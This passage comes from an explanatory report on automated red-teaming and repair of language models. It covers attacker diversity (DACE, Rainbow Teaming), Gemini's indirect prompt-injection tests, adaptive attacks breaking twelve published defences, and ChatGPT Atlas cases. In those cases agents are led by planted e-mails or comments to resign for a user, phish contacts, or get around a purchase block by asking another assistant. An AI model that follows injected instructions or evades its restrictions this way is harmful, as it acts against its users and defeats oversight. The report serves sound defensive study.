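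The last two rows come from a test of whether old successes still predict new ones. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same request from the previous update. Over the first 12 updates, new attacks succeeded about 13 to 14 percentage points more often if that earlier attack had succeeded, whether or not the defender was learning. The comparison is made within each request, so the difference isn't just due to some requests being easier than others.

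The advantage of copying earlier winners was 14.1 points just after a defender update and 12.7 points when the defender had not changed. Training the defender on recent winners should shrink this advantage, but given the uncertainty, any fall was no more than about three points. So an attacker can lose variety even when the defender does not change, and these defender updates did not remove the benefit of copying earlier winners.

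The result is weaker evidence about defenders that learn well. Each update took only about 12 training steps. Late in training, the defender had learned to prefer refusals on the examples it trained on, but 57–65% of its opponent's training attacks still succeeded. This was similar to the 51–67% that succeeded against the frozen defender, which faced its own opponent. Repairs that generalised better might have stopped previously successful attacks from working and forced the attacker to find different ones.

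The experiment also does not establish that a learning defender delays narrowing, although Tava's figures suggest a delay of about six updates. There was only one run each with a learning and a frozen defender, and the attackers in those runs already differed by 0.16 in variety before the first defender update, when their conditions were still identical.

Some attacks evidently had a lasting advantage, but the reason is unknown. The original defender may have been weak against them, the judge may have counted them as successes too readily, or they may have been better attacks. Tava used a single automated judge, and no person checked its decisions.

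The reward probably amplifies any advantage one kind of attack has over others. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were less varied than the full set from which they came. In the new experiment, 83–88% of the attacks written against the learning defender eventually began with the same four words. Near the end, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the others 52%. This resembles the invented example, where a modest advantage drives out an alternative that still works. But Tava did not change the reward to see whether variety recovered, or measure whether updates made particular successful attacks more likely. In the earlier runs, a family's overrepresentation among successful attacks barely predicted whether its share would grow in the next update.

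The random selection of at most 512 attacks used for each update does not explain the attacker's loss of variety, because it was as varied as the set it came from. Very large updates were not necessary for the loss either, because the attacker with half-size steps lost variety without them. A measure based on shared three-word phrases hardly changed while the embedding distances roughly halved, so a team that tracked only wording would have missed the loss.

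### Ways to keep an attacker varied

One remedy is to train the attacker against several different defenders. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They then trained one against nine frozen defenders, chosen partly for their resistance to different attacks. When they replayed the attacks found against each defender on the other eight, the attacks transferred poorly in many pairings, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. Their other evidence that the attacks were varied comes mostly from reading examples.

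Another approach rewards novelty directly. Curiosity-driven red teaming (2024) added a reward for unfamiliar attacks, and Beutel and colleagues (2024) rewarded attacks that differed from earlier attempts. *TriPlay-RL* penalises repetition and trains the attacker and defender in turn, and the changing opponent increased variety far more than the penalty did. Its attacker scored 0.588 for variety of output with both features, 0.514 without the penalty, and 0.156 without the alternating training.

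Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) object in *DACE* that most novelty rewards compare texts or embeddings, so an attacker can earn them by rewording the same trick. Their alternative builds on Rainbow Teaming (2024), which searched a grid with one axis for the type of harm and another for the style of attack. Rainbow Teaming stores attacks in the grid's cells and alters them to fill other cells, which prevents one successful style from displacing the rest. RainbowPlus and Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (both 2025) extended the method. According to Yu and colleagues, all these searches attack a fixed target.

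DACE puts a grid inside the hardening cycle. Its 12 types of harm and 10 styles, the latter taken from Rainbow Teaming, make 120 cells. The attacker names the cell it is aiming for and receives an extra reward according to how much the attack evens out the collection of past successes:

coverage reward = increase in entropy from this attack / largest increase any cell could give

Entropy here rises as attacks spread more evenly over the cells. Suppose there are only three cells, holding six, three and one attacks. A new attack in the emptiest cell earns the full reward of 1, one in the middle cell earns 0.19, and one in the fullest cell earns nothing, since DACE replaces negative values with zero. A failed attack earns half the reward. Rewording an attack doesn't move it to another cell, so the rewording earns nothing extra.

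The attacker could cheat by naming an empty cell and then writing an attack that doesn't belong in it. To check for this, Yu and colleagues ran a separate classifier on 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. The classifier agreed with the named cell at least 94% of the time.

MAGIC, an earlier method, trains an attacker and a defender together without a reward for variety. Near the end of training, DACE's attacks reached 88% of the cells and MAGIC's reached 46%. These percentages exaggerate the difference in variety, because many of the additional cells DACE reached held few attacks. The entropy was 3.46 for DACE and 3.38 for MAGIC, which correspond to about 32 and 29 equally used cells.

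The two attackers differed more strikingly against four models they had not trained against. DACE's attacker succeeded on 63% of requests halfway through training and 68% at the end. The success rate of MAGIC's attacker fell from 44% to 14%, below the 33% that an untrained attacker achieved. DACE's attacker succeeded on only 5% of requests against its own defender, so a low success rate inside a cycle does not necessarily mean that the attacker is weak.

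A cycle can also preserve variety by keeping old opponents. FORK keeps old attacker checkpoints because different ones remain strongest against different guardrails. DACE keeps old attacks instead. For each stored attack, it counts how often replays succeed (*s*) and fail (*f*), and estimates the threat as (1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*). A new entry starts with one success and an estimate of 2/3, and one failed replay lowers this to 1/2. Both counts shrink by 10% each round because evidence about an older defender becomes less relevant. The defender then trains on 64 new attacks and 32 stored ones at a time. DACE favours stored attacks that seem dangerous but also retests some whose threat is uncertain.

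### Whether variety makes a stronger defender

Yu and colleagues removed the coverage reward and the stored attacks in turn to see what each contributed. The second column shows the share of 2,000 recorded jailbreaks that got an unsafe answer from the finished defender. The last column shows how often attacks stored about a third of the way through training succeeded when replayed against that defender.

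| Training method | Recorded jailbreaks that succeeded | Grid cells filled | Old attacks that succeeded on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 19.8% | – | – |
| DACE without coverage reward | 15.0% | 34.7% | 9.4% |
| DACE without stored attacks | 16.0% | 99.1% | 24.5% |
| Full DACE | 6.8% | 100% | 7.3% |

The second and fourth rows are the most direct evidence that variety helps the defender. Adding the coverage reward almost tripled the number of filled cells and more than halved the jailbreak success rate. The third row shows that a varied attacker isn't enough by itself, because a defender that never revisits old attacks becomes vulnerable to them again. Giving MAGIC's attacker the grid without a reward for using it lowered the success rate against its defender only from 19.8% to 19.3%.

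However, each of these versions was trained only once, and the model that judged the results had also supplied the training reward. When GPT-4o judged the complete systems instead, 25.7% of the recorded jailbreaks succeeded against DACE and 26.2% against MAGIC, so DACE's advantage almost disappeared. With a third judge, the rates were 25.7% for DACE and 46.7% for MAGIC. Yu and colleagues accept that the near-zero rates in their main results do not hold under a different judge.

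Results from live attacks are better evidence for DACE as a whole. With GPT-4o as judge, DACE did better than MAGIC against five outside attack methods and against plain harmful requests on all three models tested. The average improvement ranged from 4 to 11 percentage points across the models. These comparisons also had one run each. They do not isolate the effect of variety, because DACE's defender also trained on stored attacks and processed about 50% more examples at each step.

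The comparison in CHASE also suggests this, because training on varied rewrites protected its defender against outside attack methods better than training on PAIR attacks alone. Neither of Tava's papers tests whether defenders trained on less varied attacks were weaker. A clean test would compare defenders trained on varied attacks with defenders trained on an equal number of equally successful but narrower attacks, over several runs and with an independent judge.

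Even a full grid covers only the kinds of attack its designers thought of. DACE's attacker can write attacks that fit no cell, but it earns no coverage reward for them, and every cell describes a single message. Yu and colleagues also tested attacks spread over a conversation, trying ten strategies for each harmful goal. At least one succeeded on 79.1% of goals against DACE's defender, compared with 85.4% for MAGIC and 94.9% for the original model.

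## Gemini and twelve published defences re-tested by attackers that adapt

After training Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injections, Google DeepMind's researchers replayed attacks they had prepared against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded on 92% of the test prompts with the old model, but succeeded on only 18% with the new one. The researchers then let their automated attackers target Gemini 2.5 directly, and in one scenario the best attack succeeded 94.6% of the time. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that without the second test they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

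### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini

In the tests, a user mentions something private, such as a passport number, and later in the same conversation asks Gemini to summarise the latest e-mail. That e-mail contains the attack, which succeeds if Gemini sends the private information to the attacker's address. In another version, the attack is in a shared calendar event and succeeds if Gemini copies the information into the event's description.

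The attacker cannot see the conversation, so the same message has to work on many users. Automated attackers refined their messages on one set of invented conversations, and the researchers tested the refined messages on 500 others. The attack success rate is the share of those 500 conversations in which the attacker's best message worked. This standard is demanding for the attacker, who gets only one message per user.

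The tests relied mainly on three automated attackers. Actor-Critic revises its messages using feedback from a second model, TAP searches a tree of rewordings, and Beam Search adds random text. In every scenario, at least one of them succeeded in more than 70% of conversations against Gemini 2.0 without defences. Producing a highly successful message cost less than $10.

Shi and colleagues then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, in the calendar scenario. They first tested each defence with attacks prepared against the undefended model, then let the attackers adapt to it. The table gives the highest rate any of the three attackers reached.

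| Defence | Attacks prepared without the defence | Attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Second model checks the action against the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini reviews its own answer | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Explanation and examples of injections | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Second model checks the action against the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
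| Spotlighting (markers around untrusted text) | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing of the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |

Adapting the attacks raised the highest attack success rate against six of the eight defences. Against the other two, the adapted attacks did worse, and Shi and colleagues suspect that those defences gave the search a poor signal without removing the weakness. As with AutoDojo, the higher rate should be used, which is 68.2% rather than 14.8% for the check against the retrieved text.

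Two defences held up well. The model that checks actions against the user's request never reads the untrusted text, so an attacker has no direct way to mislead it. The warning told Gemini not to reveal private information, which is what the attacker wanted, but some users will want an assistant to share such information with people they trust. Shi and colleagues think both defences are probably too well suited to this simple scenario, where the attacker needs only one extra action from the model.

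Results for a defence also did not carry over from one model to the next. In earlier e-mail tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, Spotlighting had held all three attackers to a success rate of 3% or less, but they succeeded much more often in the calendar tests on Gemini 2.0. The scenarios differ, though, and some of the earlier success came from the older model failing to answer, which it did 68% of the time under one attack. Shi and colleagues conclude that every new model needs a fresh evaluation.

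### What adversarial training added

To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers used another program to turn successful attacks into thousands of varied ones. They paired each attack with an answer in which the model did what the user had asked and ignored the injected instruction. They generated these answers by running the model with the warning from the table, and discarded bad ones using the check against the user's request. The two best defences thus helped to produce the training data for the next model, which is the kind of carry-over the flywheel claim requires.

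The training data included the e-mail tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows how the adaptive attackers did against each model without any added defence.

| Attacker | E-mail, Gemini 2.0 | E-mail, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

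Shi and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell by an average of about 47%, but the figure is in percentage points. Much of the fall comes from Beam Search, whose random text nearly stopped working. Without Beam Search, the average fall is 29 points. For an attacker who can choose the best method, the success rate fell by about half on the tool used in training and hardly at all on the other tool. TAP found its best calendar message against Gemini 2.5 after 2,160 queries, half as many as against Gemini 2.0, so there is no sign that this attack had become harder to prepare.

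The replay that gave 18% used five tools that were also absent from the training data, so familiarity with the tools can't explain the low figure. The replayed attacks came from the same programs that had supplied the training data, and Gemini 2.5 had apparently learned to recognise the attacks those programs usually produce. The adaptive test used those programs too, so an attacker with different methods might do better still. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much protection the training gives against other kinds of attack.

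Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning on Gemini 2.0, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time. In this scenario, the short warning reduced TAP's success far more than the training did, although the two together worked better than either alone.

Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard when it came out, so the training did no obvious damage to its general usefulness. But the leaderboard score doesn't measure how often the model now ignores harmless requests in an e-mail.

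### Whether more capable models were safer

Google DeepMind had run its attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. The models became much more capable in that time, but Shi and colleagues did not see a similar improvement in resistance to prompt injection, and occasionally a more capable model was easier to attack. A model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's instructions well. A weaker model sometimes failed to carry out the attack, for example by sending the attacker a placeholder instead of the passport number. Such failures make the model look secure, but they will disappear when it improves.

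More capable models can also be easier to defend. Explaining prompt injections to Gemini 1.5 and giving it examples lowered the Actor-Critic attack's success rate only from 98% to 89% on the smaller Flash model, but to 15% on the larger Pro model. The attacks were prepared against models without this defence, so Pro's advantage might shrink against an attacker that adapts to it. Shi and colleagues expect capable models to become more robust only if their developers also train or prompt them to reason about attacks.

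This makes the gains of Gemini 2.5 harder to explain. The model was both more capable than Gemini 2.0 and adversarially trained, and the researchers did not report results for a version without the adversarial training. Greater capability may have hidden part of the benefit of that training, as they suggest, or it may have produced some of the gains.

The two models also represent only one step in a cycle of attack and repair. Google DeepMind (2025) said automated red teaming had helped to increase Gemini's protection significantly, and called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family. That claim is compatible with a 94.6% attack success rate in one scenario, because a model can be the most secure so far and still fail there. Google has since described a continuing process for its Workspace office software, in which internal and external programmes look for new attacks and engineers use the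 findings to improve the defences. The internal content-safety scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come from automated evaluations, not red teaming, so they do not extend the comparison between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5.

Public contests show some sign of progress. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) cites a 2026 Google DeepMind document as saying that recent leading models have come close to saturating a prompt injection arena in which people had earlier broken such models. It also notes that some automated search methods work less well on larger and newer models. Both findings would fit a real improvement, but Gemini's history is a reason not to infer one from attacks that no longer work.

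### The precedent in image classification

Researchers who defended image classifiers had made the same mistake years earlier. Many attacks on these classifiers follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to make the classifier's answer worse. A defence can hide the gradient, for example by adding random noise, so that the attack fails even though harmful changes still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference relied on this effect. They argued that a defence must be tested by an attacker who knows its finished form, and that any later change to it requires a new attack.

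The advice became standard, but it was harder to follow than it looked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences, even though their developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single attack method broke all thirteen. Researchers also adopted a list of five warning signs of hidden gradients and began to treat defences that showed none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) then pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case.

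### Twelve defences for language models

Carlini and Tramèr later joined Nasr and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Gemini tests, to try the same approach on language models. They chose twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques:

- prompting: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) and RPO (which searches for a protective instruction);
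- training on attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign;
- filtering by a separate detector: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor;
- secrets that the attacker supposedly doesn't know: Data Sentinel and MELON.

Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defences deliberately, not at random. They left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would inevitably have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that such systems suit only some tasks. Still, the finding that none of the twelve was robust does not extend to every known defence.

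For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work from four families: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. The automated search used a language model to revise earlier attempts and could make up to 800 queries per scenario. After each attempt, it received the agent's output and, if there was a detector, the detector's confidence score.

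Most of the original papers had claimed attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, but the search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel, whose developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

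On AgentDojo, the defences can be compared with having no defence. The attack success rate here is the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one successful attack. The fixed attack is a standard template from the benchmark. Utility measures how well the system still does its ordinary work.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Utility | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
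|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a defence's perfect score on that test is as little evidence that it works as it was in the ACEA test. The adaptive search reached a 75% success rate against the same model without a defence, and its results do differ between defences. Spotlighting and PIGuard cut that rate by about a third, which is useful but leaves it far above the near-zero rates first claimed.

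PIGuard was the strongest defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it more than tripled the median number of queries. But it cut utility almost in half, so some of the protection may come from blocking too much.

MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. It raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs, since the instruction must then have come from the untrusted text. The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacking model had no description of MELON. When given one, the attacking model soon found attacks that behaved differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

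#### The human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants did not know whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. In 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the participants succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%.

The 100% combines all participants' results and means that at least one of them succeeded in each scenario, whereas the search had only one run per scenario. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

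Most individual submissions failed. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. Although MELON counts as broken, it considerably increased the effort needed for a successful attack in that challenge. This evidence is rough, because participants chose how much effort to spend on each challenge. In another challenge, 44% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 29% without it, and Spotlighting's markers are unlikely to have made the model that much weaker.

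Nasr and colleagues tested each defence once, and nobody repaired the defences and tested them again. The results therefore show that the first re-test was often too easy, but not that further rounds of repair and testing would have failed. Nasr and colleagues do expect training against a fixed set of attacks to fail. They think training can give real robustness only if the attacker keeps adapting during it, as in the min-max training of Madry and colleagues.

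### Newer tests

In several tests from 2026, adaptive attacks also succeeded more often than fixed ones, though the size of the gap varied. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed and adaptive attack on each of several defences. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones, and on a small Llama model it rose by 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the defences that did best against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on that group succeeded up to 50% of the time. This is well below the rates Nasr and colleagues reached, perhaps because the attackers, models and budgets differed. The paper also presents a competing defence, so its writers had an interest in showing that existing ones fail.

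*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past each of the eight defences tested more than half the time. Deep and colleagues ran their adaptive attacker against three commercial models with default safety settings, and all three revealed every secret they were meant to protect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer.

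Some developers now attack their own defences before publication. Progent uses rules outside the model to restrict what an agent may do. Its developers tried to manipulate the part of the system that updates those rules, and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. This is more informative than a fixed test, but the people who built the defence still decided how to attack it, as with the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes an outside test that LaunchSafe Research ran for this reason. The test used a weaker open model and gave the same tasks to an unprotected agent under a standard attack, to Progent under the same attack, and to Progent under an adaptive attack. Comparing the three shows how much protection Progent adds and how much of it is lost when the attacker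 adapts.

### Whether the attackers are too strong

A company might object that nobody will attack its e-mail assistant with such resources. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power and say they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Their search also used detector scores that a real product might hide. The Gemini tests left out the safeguards around the model and assumed unlimited queries and no monitoring. *Beyond Pattern Matching* attributes the success of such attacks to the attacker having access to either the model's gradients or the boundary at which a detector raises an alarm.

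That access explains only part of the results, since the contestants had neither kind and still got through. The sender of a malicious e-mail usually can't watch the victim's assistant respond, but can practise on their own account and then send the finished message to other people. The Gemini tests were similar, since the attackers practised on invented users and the researchers tested the resulting attacks on others. An attack that costs less than $10 or takes a few dozen queries is also within reach of an ordinary criminal. When Shi and colleagues let a program randomly change the spelling of a weak message, its success rate on held-out conversations rose from 4% to 32% within 100 steps.

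The objection is stronger when an attack takes hundreds of attempts to succeed and the operator can notice them. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. This is a sensible standard for a claim of security, but a company may still gain a lot from making attacks ten times as expensive. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend detectors to stop unsophisticated attackers. In the image literature, *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) asked whether defences that fail against an attacker with full knowledge might hold against a weaker one.

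A test with a strong attacker, like any laboratory test, cannot measure the success rate in live traffic, but it can find weaknesses before anyone else does. Google says in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that it makes its attacks as strong as possible because weak ones reveal little about a system's vulnerability. Weak attackers also tend to become stronger once someone publishes a method or a better model comes out. It is therefore sensible to test with a strong attacker and report the resources each success required.

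### Rules for an honest re-test

Suppose the company has trained its e-mail assistant on the 40 successful attacks from the first round and wants to know whether the repair worked. The evidence from Gemini and the twelve defences supports the following rules.

1. The attacker knows the repair. The red team gets a description of the new training and any new filter, and may practise against the repaired assistant. Otherwise the company will measure how long its secret lasts, as with MELON.
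2. The attacker has a stated budget. The company might allow 800 queries for each goal and report the success rate after 10, 100 and 800. It should also say whether one message had to work for many users or the attacker could tailor a message to each. A rate of 5% after ten queries and 90% after 800 would mean that limits on repeated attempts are worth having.
3. The attacker did not supply the training attacks. A new team or a different program should do the final test, with some tools and goals that were absent from training. The calendar results for Gemini 2.5 show how much can depend on the tools alone.
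4. The old attacks stay in the test, and the original assistant takes it too, as in the earlier comparison of the first two rounds.

Testing should not end when an automated attacker fails. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports difficulty reproducing the results of a published automated method, while handwritten injections succeeded 82% to 88% of the time on the same models. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers also try to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for outsiders to try.

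The third rule becomes harder to follow in a cycle of many rounds. Athalye and colleagues compared the final adaptive attack to test data in machine learning, which a developer must keep separate from training data. Once the company trains on what the new team has found, that team's attacks become training data too, and the next re-test needs another attacker.

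## ChatGPT Atlas and prompt injection

In October 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that opens pages, clicks and types as the user would, often while logged in to the user's accounts. Security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a shared document could steer the agent. On 22 December, OpenAI announced a security update for the agent and described the loop of attack and repair that had produced it. OpenAI intended this loop to keep running on a product that people were using, unlike the Gemini tests, which compared two models.

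### The attacker and its simulator

OpenAI's attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections that work on the browser agent. It tries to make the agent take actions such as sending an e-mail or making a bank transfer. The agent may take dozens of steps before it is clear whether an attack has worked, and reinforcement learning can work with such late and infrequent rewards. OpenAI reports that most earlier automated attackers found only simple failures, such as a single unwanted tool call, while this one could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

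Scoring the attacks is also difficult. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a forerunner of this work, points out that no single grader covers everything an attacker might want an injection to do.

While it is still reasoning, the attacker can test a draft injection by sending it to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had come across the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before submitting a final version.

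OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so this record gives OpenAI's own attacker an advantage over them. Suppose an injection succeeds only if the agent reads it, then mistakes it for the user's wish, then acts without asking for confirmation. The attacker has ten ideas for each step, one of which works. If it learns only whether the whole attack succeeded, it has to search 1,000 combinations, which takes about 500 tries on average. If it can see which step failed, it can solve the steps one at a time, which takes about 15. Real outsiders can watch some of the agent's actions, so their disadvantage is smaller.

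OpenAI also knows its own defences and can spend more on computing than most outside attackers. It builds its own attacker from its most advanced models, so the attacker improves whenever the models do. But that improvement would happen even if nobody repaired anything, and new models help outside attackers too, so it is weak support for the flywheel claim.

A faster search lets the developer find attacks first only if both sides are looking for the same ones. OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies that had appeared neither in its human red-teaming nor in outside reports. This suggests that the attacker works well, but also that its search overlaps little with the others. Outsiders may therefore know of attacks that OpenAI's attacker has missed, as Paddy does in Anderson's example.

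### From a resignation letter to a release

OpenAI illustrated the loop with one of the attacks it found. The attacker placed an e-mail in a user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent opened the e-mail, treated the instruction as authoritative and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

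When the attacker finds a new class of attack like this, OpenAI uses it for adversarial training, giving priority to attacks that still succeed. In this case the training produced a new checkpoint of the agent.

OpenAI also uses the records of successful attacks to look for weaknesses outside the model, in its monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and the surrounding system. An obvious question about the resignation letter is why the agent could write to the chief executive without first asking the user. OpenAI then released the new checkpoint to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards. In its demonstration, the updated agent recognised the e-mail as an injection.

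That demonstration is a static replay of one attack. OpenAI published no attack success rate from before or after the update, no rates by round and no false positive rate. It is still reasonable to conclude that the loop can complete a full round on a live product and that it found at least one serious failure before any known attacker used it. The post doesn't show whether the new checkpoint resists related attacks, whether success rates fell over several rounds, or whether this round made the next one easier. OpenAI words the "compounding cycle" as a forecast, writing that it "can" make attacks more difficult and costly when combined with new research and other security controls.

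### What outside testers found

*Hardening OpenAI's Atlas*, by researchers at the security company Zenity, calls the update meaningful progress but doubts two of the precautions OpenAI recommends to users. One is to read confirmation requests carefully. In Zenity's tests, Atlas sometimes asked before opening a link in a page and sometimes didn't. An attacker who influences what the agent reads might also influence its confirmation requests, so that the user approves a harmless-sounding request and authorises something else. The other is to use the agent while logged out. The researchers agree that this is much safer, but many tasks people want an agent for, such as managing e-mail, require a login.

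Zenity reported two working attacks on Atlas to OpenAI in January 2026 and published them in August. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, both began with a comment planted under a post on X. In one, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the post. The comment diverted the agent to a malicious page, and the agent then sent phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In the other, the agent filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

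OpenAI had barred Atlas from pressing the final purchase button. That restriction held, but the agent got around it by asking Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. A simulator would have revealed this gap only if it included Rufus.

OpenAI acknowledged the report, but SecurityWeek described the attacks as still unpatched at publication, about seven months later. That delay is a poor result for a loop that OpenAI calls a rapid response, although no simple patch exists because the attacks exploit the browser's intended function of reading pages from one site and acting on others. The delay doesn't show that the December update failed, because Zenity gave two demonstrations and no success rate, and may have found the attacks before the update. Zenity also sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from alarming results.

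Other companies' browsers had the same problem. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that Zenity took over five AI browsers, including Claude in Chrome while it was set to ask before acting. Some companies issued patches, and others replied that the behaviour was intended. After Perplexity blocked its Comet browser from accessing local files, Zenity got past the fix twice.

A longer series of tests on Atlas is unlikely. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled the browser to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent into the ChatGPT desktop app. Prompt injection remains a problem for the agent there.

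### What OpenAI published and changed in 2026

OpenAI's next security measure for ChatGPT restricted its features rather than retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) presents an optional setting that limits or turns off features connecting ChatGPT to the web and other services, including live web access. OpenAI first offered the setting to business customers and extended it to personal accounts in June. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) describes the restriction as deterministic, meaning that ordinary program code enforces it regardless of the model's output.

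Later in February, OpenAI made the Atlas agent more persistent at tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of e-mails, according to the release notes in *ChatGPT Atlas*. An agent that reads 300 messages has more chances to encounter a prompt injection than one that stops after 30. In the earlier bookkeeping model, such a feature adds exposure while repairs remove it.

The first substantial figures came in July with GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models hardened with GPT-Red, failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection. GPT-5.5 was only four months older (The Hacker News, 2026).

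In a direct injection, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. The main threat to a browser agent is indirect injection, which arrives in the content the agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures for both kinds from an August update. NeuralTrust, another security vendor, quotes the model's June scores on two sets of attacks. One set came through connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as a mailbox, and the other through function calls, which the model uses to operate other software. The table combines these figures and converts the scores into the share of attacks that succeeded.

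| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Direct injections written by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 3.77% |
| Attacks through connectors | 0% |
| Attacks through function calls | 9% |

The same model can thus appear nearly perfect or plainly vulnerable, depending on the test. The connector test uses known attacks and is the only one here with scores for a series of releases. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), four successive ChatGPT models resist 99.8%, 100%, 99.8% and 100% of these attacks. The first model scored so close to the maximum that the test could not have shown progress in later ones, however large.

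If attempts were independent, a 3.77% success rate per attempt would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success after 18 attempts. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against the two smaller models, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), than against Sol, so greater capability again did not obviously improve resistance. TechRepublic stresses that these are laboratory rates. GMagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* lists attacks that use images or several turns of conversation among the gaps that OpenAI concedes, so people still have to test for them.

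OpenAI's figures are consistent with real progress on direct injection between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. But they compare only these two models, which also differ in other ways, and they don't cover the December rounds on Atlas.

### Why the NCSC doubts that training can solve the problem

Two weeks before the Atlas post, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, took a less hopeful view. SQL injection is an old attack on websites in which someone types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data. Programmers can prevent it completely by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data as a command.

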